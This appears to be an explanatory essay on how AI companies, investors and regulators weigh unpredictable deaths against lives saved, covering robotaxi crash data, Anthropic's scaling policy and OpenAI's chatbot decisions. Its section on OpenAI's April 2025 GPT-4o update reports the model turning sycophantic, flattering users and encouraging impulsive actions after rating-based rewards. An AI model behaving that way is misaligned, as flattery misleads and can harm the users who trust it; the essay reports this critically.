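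Risk analysts often extend HSE's disaster limit to larger death tolls by lowering the allowed frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. For ten million deaths, that gives a limit of 1 in a billion a year, about two million times lower than 1 in 470. HSE wrote its limit for a single industrial site, not for a technology used around the world, but adjusting for that difference seems unlikely to close a gap this wide.

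*Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* (Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt, 2017) argues that people usually take less care to protect unpredictable statistical lives than predictable ones. Road deaths are predictable statistical lives, since officials can forecast next year's total fairly accurately without knowing who will die. The ten million are unpredictable statistical lives, because most likely none of them will die. Nobody can identify the victims in either case, so the identified victim effect can't explain any difference in how people treat the two.

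One cause they give is that common ways of estimating small probabilities tend to underestimate them. Suppose a type of laboratory has a 1-in-200 chance of a disastrous leak each year. Over 50 years, there is a 78% chance of no leak, and an analyst who relied on that record would estimate the risk at zero. In the other 22% of cases, the analyst would estimate it at 1 in 50 or more, which is too high. The errors balance on average, but most analysts will underestimate the risk. For an AI catastrophe, the record is certain to be empty, because people would not still be debating whether one could happen if one had already killed ten million people.

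The other cause is that ignoring such risks can be rational for a company. If a product predictably kills ten people a year, courts could make its maker pay $14.2 million per death, or $142 million a year, so a large company would want to fix the product. If a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of killing ten million people, the expected harm at the same rate is $1.42 trillion. But the company can't lose more than it's worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion, less than a thousandth of the harm. Officials have similar incentives because they will probably have left office before an unlikely disaster happens.

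Lipsitch and his colleagues offer an argument, not an experiment, and they don't claim the difference always appears. Nobody seems to have tested it on people who make decisions about AI. If Lipsitch and his colleagues are right, better arithmetic alone would not remove the difference, and there is some evidence for that from the public. In one experiment in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply an event's probability by its consequences, with practice questions and feedback. The lesson taught them that even an unlikely disaster can deserve priority if the stakes are high enough, but it did not change how they ranked preventing human extinction against other priorities.

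Lipsitch and colleagues see no ethical reason to give unpredictable deaths less weight, and point out that risks can become predictable when someone adds them up. If 1,000 laboratories each have a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 100 people, most of their directors will never see one, but a national regulator should expect about one a year. The regulator can learn the true rate from experience and make every laboratory pay for better safety.

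This works much less well for a catastrophe that could happen only once, because no regulator can observe its rate. The size of such a catastrophe also limits one of the remedies they propose, compulsory liability insurance. An insurer would have its own money at stake, so it would examine companies' safety measures and charge dangerous companies more. That could work for accidents that kill dozens or hundreds of people. But ten million deaths at $14.2 million each come to $142 trillion, more than the whole world produces in a year. No insurer could pay that, so an insurer has the same reason as the company to ignore most of the harm. For risks of that size, only a limit enforced before the system is released would protect the people who might die.

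## How have companies and regulators weighed deaths caused by self-driving cars against deaths prevented?

Self-driving car crashes, unlike a one-time catastrophe, happen often enough for researchers to count them and compare them with human drivers' crashes. This makes self-driving cars the clearest case in which decision-makers can estimate both how many people an AI system saves and how many it kills. The evidence concerns people who actually make decisions about AI, but it is limited to the statements and actions of a few companies and regulators.

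### The argument for an early launch

In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, asked how many lives the country would lose if it waited for perfect self-driving cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to answer in their report *The Enemy of Good* (2017), which RAND summarizes in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

In essence, their model adds up each year's deaths like this:

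deaths = human miles × human death rate + software miles × software death rate

It then compares the total with that in a future without self-driving cars. The user sets how fast people adopt the cars, how quickly the cars improve, how much people drive and how safe ordinary cars become. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* explains that the model predicts none of these.

Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios, including these two:

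| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Delaying the release of self-driving cars leads to 520,000 more deaths than releasing them early. Probably few of those deaths occur in the first years, when the cars released early are rare and only slightly safer than human drivers. But those cars become about 90% safer than today's drivers by 2035, and under the delayed release, sales don't begin until 2040.

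The early launch saved more lives in every scenario over the long term and in "nearly all conditions" over the short term, according to the report as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

The result depends on assumptions that all the scenarios share. In each one, the cars are already safer than the average driver when they go on sale, although Kalra admitted that nobody had an accepted way to check this beforehand. The cars also improve faster when they drive more miles on public roads. If developers could make them equally safe with simulations and small supervised fleets, fewer people would die as a result of waiting.

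Kalra's main worry was a public backlash. She warned that one crash, even by a relatively safe car, could "grind the industry to a halt", and thought the best time to launch was probably somewhere between the two extremes. The table gives a rough idea of how likely a backlash would have to be. Suppose an early launch might provoke a permanent ban, which would save nobody, while a late launch carries no such risk. The two are equally good when

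1.1 million × (1 − chance of a ban) = 580,000

which gives a chance of about 47%. If a ban were temporary, it would have to be likelier still to make waiting the better choice.

RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and stated that neither he nor his employers influenced the report.

### A billion miles

NHTSA estimated that 1.10 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2025, or 11 per billion miles. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, but the first half of 2025 was also below that year's average. Suppose robotaxis take over a billion miles of typical driving:

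| Driver | Deaths | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | – |
| Robotaxis that are 10% safer | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| Robotaxis that are 80% safer | 2.2 | 8.8 |

The two people killed by the safer robotaxis would probably not be among the eleven whom human drivers would have killed, because software makes different mistakes from people, in different places. All eleven would then live, and two other people would die. Reporters could name those two and their families could sue, but nobody could identify the eleven who were saved, just as nobody can name most of the patients who die waiting for a good drug.

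The robotaxis that are only 10% safer resemble the early cars in Kalra and Groves's model. They would kill nine people for every net life saved, and each death could lead to a trial before the kind of jury that punished carmakers for weighing lives against costs. Launching early therefore saves the most lives in the model but is also most likely to provoke the backlash that Kalra feared.

### Mawakana's answer

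Tekedra Mawakana is co-chief executive of Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project. The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death* reports that an editor from the news site TechCrunch asked her at a conference in October 2025 to imagine that robotaxis had reduced traffic deaths overall, but that a Waymo was directly involved in a fatal crash. The editor asked whether society would accept a death that a robot might have caused.

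"I think that society will," Mawakana replied. She added that the challenge was making sure society held companies to "a high enough bar on safety". Waymo's staff talk about "when" a fatal crash will happen, not "whether", and plan for it, she said. She also said the company slows down "all the time" to fix problems and had stopped to deal with robotaxis that blocked emergency vehicles. In her view, a company that hides its safety data has not earned the right to make roads safer.

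Mawakana was predicting how the public would react to such a death, though the headline could suggest that she considered it acceptable. The question already assumed that robotaxis saved lives overall. Talking about "when" is realistic, since any company that drives enough miles will eventually be involved in a fatal crash. Her answer does not show how many expected deaths Waymo would tolerate to launch in a city a year earlier. The call for a high bar may well be sincere, but it also benefits Waymo, which publishes far more safety data than its rivals.

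### What the crash data show

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By its account, they had 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes instead of 58. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

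Waymo's researchers estimate the human crash rate from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

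Companies have an interest in how such a comparison turns out, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made one in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Of these police-reportable crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which covered about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

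Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The advantage was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%. Nobody was inside the Waymo in almost half of the 64 crashes, which reduces injuries but doesn't mean the car drove better. Human drivers also deal with snow and other conditions that Waymo's cars have rarely faced.

Teoh and his colleagues still had to rely on Waymo for its mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody can tell how often their vehicles crash per mile, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

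Deaths are harder to assess because, as Waymo acknowledges, it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. Human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 22 per billion miles. This is higher than the national rate of 11 deaths per billion miles, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each driver. At 22 per billion miles, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

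Reyes Law, a law firm that reviewed public records, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymos through August 2026. One, in Dallas, happened after June and outside the five cities in Waymo's data, which leaves at most two to compare with the six expected if Waymos were as likely as people to be in a fatal crash. Even at that rate, there would be about a 6% chance of two or fewer. The record is encouraging, but it could be luck, and the law firm's list may be incomplete.

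### Has a robotaxi been at fault for a death?

No investigator seems to have publicly found a driverless robotaxi at fault for a death. In the Dallas crash, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*, a car hit a man who was crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way. In January 2025 a driver in San Francisco hit stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. NBC Bay Area reported that Waymo blamed the human driver.

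The pattern is similar in less deadly crashes. In 2025, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reviewed 45 crashes and attributed most to human error. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a wheel came off.

The public has therefore not yet had to react to a death that a Waymo clearly caused, and Mawakana's prediction remains untested.

### Uber after Elaine Herzberg's death

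Herzberg's death is the closest thing to a test case, although the Uber car that killed her had a human operator. Uber immediately stopped testing on public roads. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test there, and in May 2018 Uber closed its Arizona operation. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, with two operators in each car.

Uber kept its self-driving unit for almost three years after Herzberg died, then sold it to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020. By then the unit had lost hundreds of millions of dollars and the pandemic had badly damaged Uber's main business. Teoh and colleagues therefore overstate the crash's effect on Uber when they write that it and a later crash involving the robotaxi company Cruise were enough to shut down both programs.

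Even an executive who cared only about statistical lives would have had good reason to halt the tests immediately. Uber's test cars had driven roughly three million miles by March 2018. At the 2025 rate for human drivers, 0.03 deaths would be expected over that distance, so if the cars had been as safe as average drivers, the chance of a death by then would have been only about 1 in 30. Herzberg's death was therefore evidence that the program was unusually dangerous, much as the Lion Air crash was evidence about the 737 MAX.

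### Cruise and the missing account

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Another driver caused the first impact, but the robotaxi's software caused the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise first showed it a video that ended when the car stopped, before the dragging, and that officials learned about the dragging from another agency. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that Cruise staff had meant to play the whole video, but had connection problems and did not mention the dragging out loud.

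The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying mainly that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and Cruise paid another $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take to expand in a competitive market.

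The state let Cruise keep driving for three weeks after the injury, so harm to an identified victim was not enough on its own to make the state stop the company. We can't fully separate the effects of the dragging and the withheld information, because officials learned about both at about the same time. But the two fines were for what Cruise reported, not for the injury. Regulators also have good reason to treat withheld information as seriously as a crash. Cruise's incomplete account gave officials reason to doubt everything else it had told them about its cars, beyond the one dangerous flaw that the dragging revealed.

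A Waymo crash in January 2026 provides a loose comparison. The car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB found that it was traveling at 17 mph and braked, and that the child reported minor injuries. Waymo told the federal regulator the same day, according to NHTSA (2026). The regulator opened an evaluation covering about 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo continued to operate. The prompt report may have helped, and the child's much milder injuries presumably did too.

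### A cat and some school buses

In October 2025 a Waymo killed KitKat, a well-loved neighborhood cat in San Francisco. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that the death prompted an outcry and calls for stricter regulation. A week later another Waymo hit a small dog. Human drivers kill many cats without anyone demanding new traffic laws, so people seem to have reacted both because they knew KitKat and because a machine had killed it.

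The outcry did not visibly slow Waymo, which announced three months later that it would start carrying passengers to and from San Francisco's airport.

The same October, federal officials opened an investigation into reports that Waymos were failing to stop for school buses, though no one was known to have been hurt. Waymo recalled its software in December. Judging from these few cases, regulators acted more on signs of a defect than out of sympathy for a victim.

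### Why people want cars to be much safer than drivers

Slightly safer self-driving cars may not satisfy the public, even if they never cause a scandal. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan investigated why in three studies with 4,566 participants, published in the 2021 paper "How safe is safe enough?" They found that people were reluctant to adopt self-driving cars unless the cars met extremely high safety standards.

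Shariff and his colleagues identified two causes. Most people believe they drive better than average, and someone who thinks they are 60% safer than the average driver will see a car that is only 50% safer as a step down. People also tend to distrust algorithms, even ones that outperform humans. The researchers found both tendencies hard to overcome and suggested that companies might do better to advertise something other than safety. They studied consumers, so their results help explain the pressure on executives and regulators but not how those decision-makers think.

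Some of the demand for extra safety is reasonable. Teoh and colleagues point out that average human crash rates include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Drunk drivers are involved in about 30% of US traffic deaths but drive a small share of the miles. Leaving those deaths out would lower the rate from 11 deaths per billion miles to about 7.7. A robotaxi 10% safer than average would cause 9.9, so a sober driver who switched to one could be worse off.

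The same problem could reverse Kalra and Groves's result in the first years after a launch. Robotaxis slightly safer than the average driver would increase deaths if they mainly replaced sober drivers, but would save more lives than the average suggests if they mainly took drunk people home. This would matter little for Waymo if its cars prevent deaths as well as they seem to prevent injuries, because 2.2 deaths per billion miles is far below 7.7. A regulator considering a less proven company's cars would need to know whose driving the cars would replace.

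## How have AI companies and investors justified releasing chatbots and advanced models?

Researchers can count robotaxi crashes and compare them with human drivers' crashes, but nobody has a similar count of the deaths that chatbots cause and prevent. Executives and investors therefore defend chatbots and advanced models mainly with arguments. They commonly argue that the total good outweighs the harm, that delay causes deaths, that a less careful company would otherwise release first, and that companies can fix harms after release.

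Public statements show which reasons people expect others to accept. They are weaker evidence of what those people believe, because the speakers may also want to attract customers, staff or investors. Most of the evidence below comes from what people who make decisions about AI have said and done. The main exception is a Facebook memo about its social network, which applies to AI only by analogy.

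### The total good outweighs the harm

On June 18, 2016, Andrew Bosworth, a vice president at Facebook, posted a memo to employees titled "The Ugly". The Next Web (2018) published the text after BuzzFeed revealed it. Bosworth said that connecting people might save someone on the brink of suicide, but that it might also lead to a death by exposing someone to bullies, or help terrorists coordinate an attack. "And still we connect people," he wrote. He called anything that connected more people more often "*de facto* good". Raicu writes in *We Connect People* that Bosworth posted the memo a day after Facebook Live captured a man's fatal shooting in Chicago.

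Bosworth never weighed the total benefits of growth against its harms, although his memo sounds like an argument that the benefits are greater. That comparison requires estimating both, and stopping if the harms are larger. Bosworth treated growth as good whatever its consequences, so an executive who agreed with him would have had no reason to estimate how many people might die.

When the memo leaked in March 2018, Bosworth said he had not agreed with it even when he wrote it (Ortutay, 2018, *Facebook exec disavows his own his provocative memo*), and that he had wanted to start a discussion. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that he and most people at the company had disagreed strongly and had "never believed the ends justify the means", according to The Next Web. Both men had an obvious reason to distance themselves from the memo. But the memo's title suggests that Bosworth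 knew how the argument would sound, so his explanation is plausible. The memo shows that a senior executive put this argument to his staff, but not that the company based any decision on it.

The AI company Anthropic has promised to make the comparison that Bosworth skipped. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires it to publish a report every three to six months on whether the benefits of its models justify their catastrophic risks. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to measure the benefits or risks in deaths or dollars. Anthropic's chief executive and another company official make the final judgment, although outsiders must review some of the reports.

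Anthropic also counts the harm done by excessive caution. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that an unhelpful answer is "never trivially 'safe'". A chatbot that refuses to answer a medical question can hurt someone, much as the FDA can by rejecting a good drug. But Anthropic earns money from helpful answers, so it also has a commercial reason to emphasize this harm.

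### Delay costs lives

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, made the best-known version of this argument in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes his claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called it "a form of murder" when people die because others stopped the AI that could have saved them from existing. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his view that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and AI could achieve together.

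Andreessen is right that slowing a useful technology can kill people whom nobody will identify. Kalra and Groves made the same argument about self-driving cars, but they stated how safe the cars would be at launch and how quickly they would improve. Andreessen did not estimate how many lives AI would save or how many people it might kill.

The word "any" is the weak point in Andreessen's argument, because waiting can save lives overall if it reduces the risk of a catastrophe enough, as with the ten-year delay in the Australian survey. And if delaying AI that would have saved people is a form of murder, as he claims, then releasing it early should be too when waiting would have saved more people.

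404 Media replied that Andreessen was attacking a straw man, since most of the people he criticized like technology. In 2025, his firm helped launch and fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes candidates who favor strict AI regulation. That spending suggests he means what he says about regulation, but it is weak evidence of how much he cares about the lives at stake, because his firm would also profit from weaker rules.

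### A less careful company would go first

Anthropic builds AI even though its leaders think AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. Askell and colleagues call this "a calculated bet". They argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. They consider commercial success central to the company's mission because it pays for research on the most advanced models and gives Anthropic influence over policy and the rest of the industry.

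The success of this bet depends on how Anthropic changes the race it joins. Suppose the other developers would create a 10% risk of catastrophe by themselves. A careful company then enters, with a 30% chance of building the decisive system first, and would halve the risk if it did:

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.5%

The world is safer by 1.5 percentage points. But an additional strong competitor may also make everyone hurry. If the hurry raised each developer's risk by a fifth, the total would be

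0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 12% = 10.2%

which is slightly worse than if the careful company had stayed out. Nobody can measure these quantities, and Anthropic's executives have a financial interest in the favorable answer, like the advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments. Every developer can also make this argument about its rivals, though they can't all be more careful than one another.

The same reasoning led Anthropic to drop a safety commitment in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. One executive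 told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

Anthropic retained two narrower promises. If it has a clear lead in highly capable AI, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay to match its competitors if there is strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk. Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors' unreleased models, which may be very little. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

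### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized a public statement against this strategy. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

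*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center's more specific charges that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its commitment to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. By November 24, more than 1,000 people had signed, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included safety researchers who want to slow AI down and "accelerationists" who want it built as fast as possible. The signers presumably agree more about Anthropic's conduct than about what it should do instead.

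The signatories and Anthropic are partly answering different questions. The statement is about whether Anthropic is safe, while the company's bet requires only that it be safer than whoever would otherwise lead, which could be true even if Anthropic is dangerous. To refute the bet, critics would have to show that Anthropic speeds up the race by more than it improves safety, and the statement estimates neither effect. Anthropic would have to show that it has made other developers safer. There is a little evidence of this, since GovAI credits company safety policies like Anthropic's with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

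Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered a similar challenge in October. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for regulation, asked why anyone should trust the company after a leak of draft legislation it had secretly circulated to lawmakers. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized an MIT Technology Review article, Amodei replied that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which building AI responsibly raises standards across the industry. He also acknowledged making mistakes.

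Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said the two companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety, Fortune (2026) reported. This is one employee's judgment, but he knew both companies firsthand and gave up his job over it.

Anthropic has also faced consequences for some of its limits. It refused the US military's request to use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have given in. But the dispute was about what a customer could do with a model, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model while a rival caught up.

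### What Anthropic's investors accepted

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. The company also cautioned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that ten million deaths would cost more than the world produces in a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thought the company was playing down the danger. In his reading, self-improving AI is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company would slow down only together with the rest of the industry.

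Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). The article points out that securities law requires a company to warn people who buy its shares, but that nobody asked everyone else who would bear the risk.

Investors who buy Anthropic shares are not necessarily accepting a 10% chance of extinction in return for a profit. They may think that Anthropic will build the same models whoever owns its shares, so refusing to buy would protect nobody. The risk of extinction also gives a selfish investor little reason to pay less. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if humanity survives. An investor who kept $100 in cash instead would have no use for it if humanity died out. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a high share price about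 how likely investors think extinction is, or how they value other people's lives.

### OpenAI's agreeable update

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has often argued that releasing AI gradually lets it learn from how people use it. This works best when problems show up quickly and the company can reverse them. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o met both conditions better than most releases, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to launch it in unusual detail.

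The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding responses that score well on several measures, and for this update it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those measures. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI thinks the ratings and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

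Before the launch, the company had three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |

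OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, but no tester explicitly named it as a problem in this update. The company had to decide whether to hold back a model with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had probably helped make the model too agreeable. A model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well in such a trial.

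The trial was also unlikely to reveal a rare but serious harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. An update that seriously harmed one user in a million would harm 500 people once all 500 million had used it. A trial with 100,000 users would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one such case, and thumbs-up ratings wouldn't reveal it.

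OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The correction was fast, but it could not undo anything users had already done on the model's advice. No public evidence establishes how many people the update harmed, if any.

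The company then added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unreliable personality, even if the user trial looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. This promise matters most, because managers at both NASA and OpenAI had gone ahead despite misgivings that people with relevant experience couldn't back up with numbers.

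In its account, OpenAI does not mention commercial pressure or any estimate of harm to users. The account is the company's own and followed widespread ridicule, but a company rarely gains by admitting that it overrode its testers. User demand still mattered afterwards. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, users protested, and within days it brought the old model back for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

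### Suicide and ChatGPT

OpenAI's decisions about suicide risk involved both named victims and very large numbers. The main events of 2025 came in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 | Adam Raine, aged 16, dies by suicide in California |
| May 2 | OpenAI writes that sycophancy can raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance |
| August 4 | OpenAI announces reminders to take breaks and says it is working with physicians on how ChatGPT responds to distress |
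| August 26 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman |
| September 2 | OpenAI sets out a 120-day plan of further safeguards |
| September 10 | Altman estimates how many people use ChatGPT and then die by suicide |
| September 29 | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 27 | OpenAI reports improvements to ChatGPT and estimates how many users show signs of suicidal planning |
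| November 6 | Seven more lawsuits accuse OpenAI of causing suicides and psychological harm |

Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so it can't have contributed to his death. Fortune (2025) reports that his parents allege an earlier version of ChatGPT coached him in planning his death. A lawyer behind the November lawsuits said OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to "emotionally entangle users". In a court filing that month, OpenAI denied causing Raine's death and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

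Altman told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that about 15,000 people die by suicide each week and that perhaps 10% of them use ChatGPT, which comes to 1,500. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said (Fortune, 2025). With the same 10% share, the World Health Organization's figure of 720,000 suicides a year gives about 1,400 a week. Ten percent is roughly the share of the world's population that used ChatGPT, so the estimate assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else.

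This is a rare example of an AI executive publicly counting statistical lives, but it isn't an estimate of deaths that ChatGPT caused. Many of the 1,500 may never have mentioned suicide to ChatGPT. The estimate also leaves out anyone alive because a conversation helped. To find the net effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who didn't use ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have made that kind of comparison for Robodebt.

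In October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users have conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society noted that this amounts to 1.2 million of OpenAI's 800 million weekly users. OpenAI cautioned that such estimates are rough, The Decoder reports. Even if all of the 1,500 people Altman mentioned were among the 1.2 million in the week they died, they would make up only one in 800 of that group.

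OpenAI can turn some of these statistical lives into identified ones by examining conversations to find out who is in danger, but this reduces users' privacy. Altman told Carlson that ChatGPT directed people to a suicide hotline but didn't contact the authorities. He thought it would be reasonable to contact them when a young person was seriously discussing suicide and the company couldn't reach the parents, according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025). A similar policy for every user would lead to many calls about people who were not about to die, and some people might stop confiding in the chatbot.

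OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the October changes, made with more than 170 mental health experts, led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. According to KTNV, clinicians found 52% fewer problematic answers in difficult test cases than GPT-4o had given, a large improvement that still left almost half as many. Converting either percentage into lives saved would require knowing how often a bad answer contributes to a death.

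### What moved OpenAI?

Announcements came faster after the Raine family sued. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes the plan OpenAI released a week later, which included stronger protections for teenagers and sending some conversations about acute distress to a more careful model. The statistics alone had not led to that plan, though OpenAI could have made Altman's estimate months earlier using only the number of suicides worldwide and the number of ChatGPT users.

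But sympathy for an identified victim is only one explanation for the timing. The lawsuit threatened OpenAI with damages, and newspapers covered it widely. Regulators and legislators were paying attention too, and in September the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and other companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots. Any of these could have sped up the work, even if Raine's story moved nobody at OpenAI.

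Some of the work also began before the lawsuit. OpenAI made its August 4 announcement three weeks earlier, and it would have needed time to recruit physicians and develop tests. The later measures covered much more than cases like Raine's, including psychosis, mania and adults who become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. If executives had been responding only to one boy's death, they would probably have concentrated on teenagers. Altman, at least, also talks as though the number of people affected matters to him. He told Carlson he loses most sleep over "very small decisions" about how a model behaves, because hundreds of millions of people talk to it.

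Most likely, OpenAI already knew about the general risk and had started to address it, and the lawsuit and publicity made the work more urgent. Dated internal documents could test this. If staff had proposed parental controls before August and executives had postponed them, the lawsuit probably prompted their release. If the controls were already scheduled for September, the lawsuit may have changed little more than the announcement.

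## When is it a mistake to favor identified people or to add up benefits?

OpenAI announced suicide safeguards faster after one boy's parents sued, but that alone doesn't show that the company made a mistake. Psychologists can measure whether people do more for an identified victim, but whether people should do more depends on what they owe to strangers they can't name. Philosophers, lawyers and economists disagree about that.

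### Adding everything up

On the aggregate view, a death is equally bad whoever dies, so ten deaths are worse than nine whether or not anyone knows the names. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for this. Suppose you are choosing a policy for a thousand people in danger, and you have an equal chance of being any one of them. One policy would save 20 of them, and another would save one person whose name you know. The first gives you a 2% chance of rescue and the second gives you 0.1%, so you would choose the first out of self-interest alone. By this standard, favoring identified victims is a bias whenever it leads to more deaths.

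By the same reasoning, enough small gains can outweigh a grave harm. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon described the best-known example in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Equipment has fallen on a technician in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match, crushing his hand and giving him painful electric shocks. To free him, the station must stop the broadcast for fifteen minutes, but the match has another hour to run.

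Scanlon thinks the station should free the trapped man immediately, however many people are watching. Adding up benefits implies that the station should wait if there are enough viewers. If each viewer would pay $1 not to miss fifteen minutes of the broadcast, 14.2 million viewers would outweigh even a death, at the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life (VSL).

Defenders of the aggregate view can reply that people already accept such trades. Some fans die driving to matches, yet people don't conclude that football should stop. Anyone who would interrupt the broadcast but not cancel the match has to explain why the two cases differ.

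### Justifying a policy to each person

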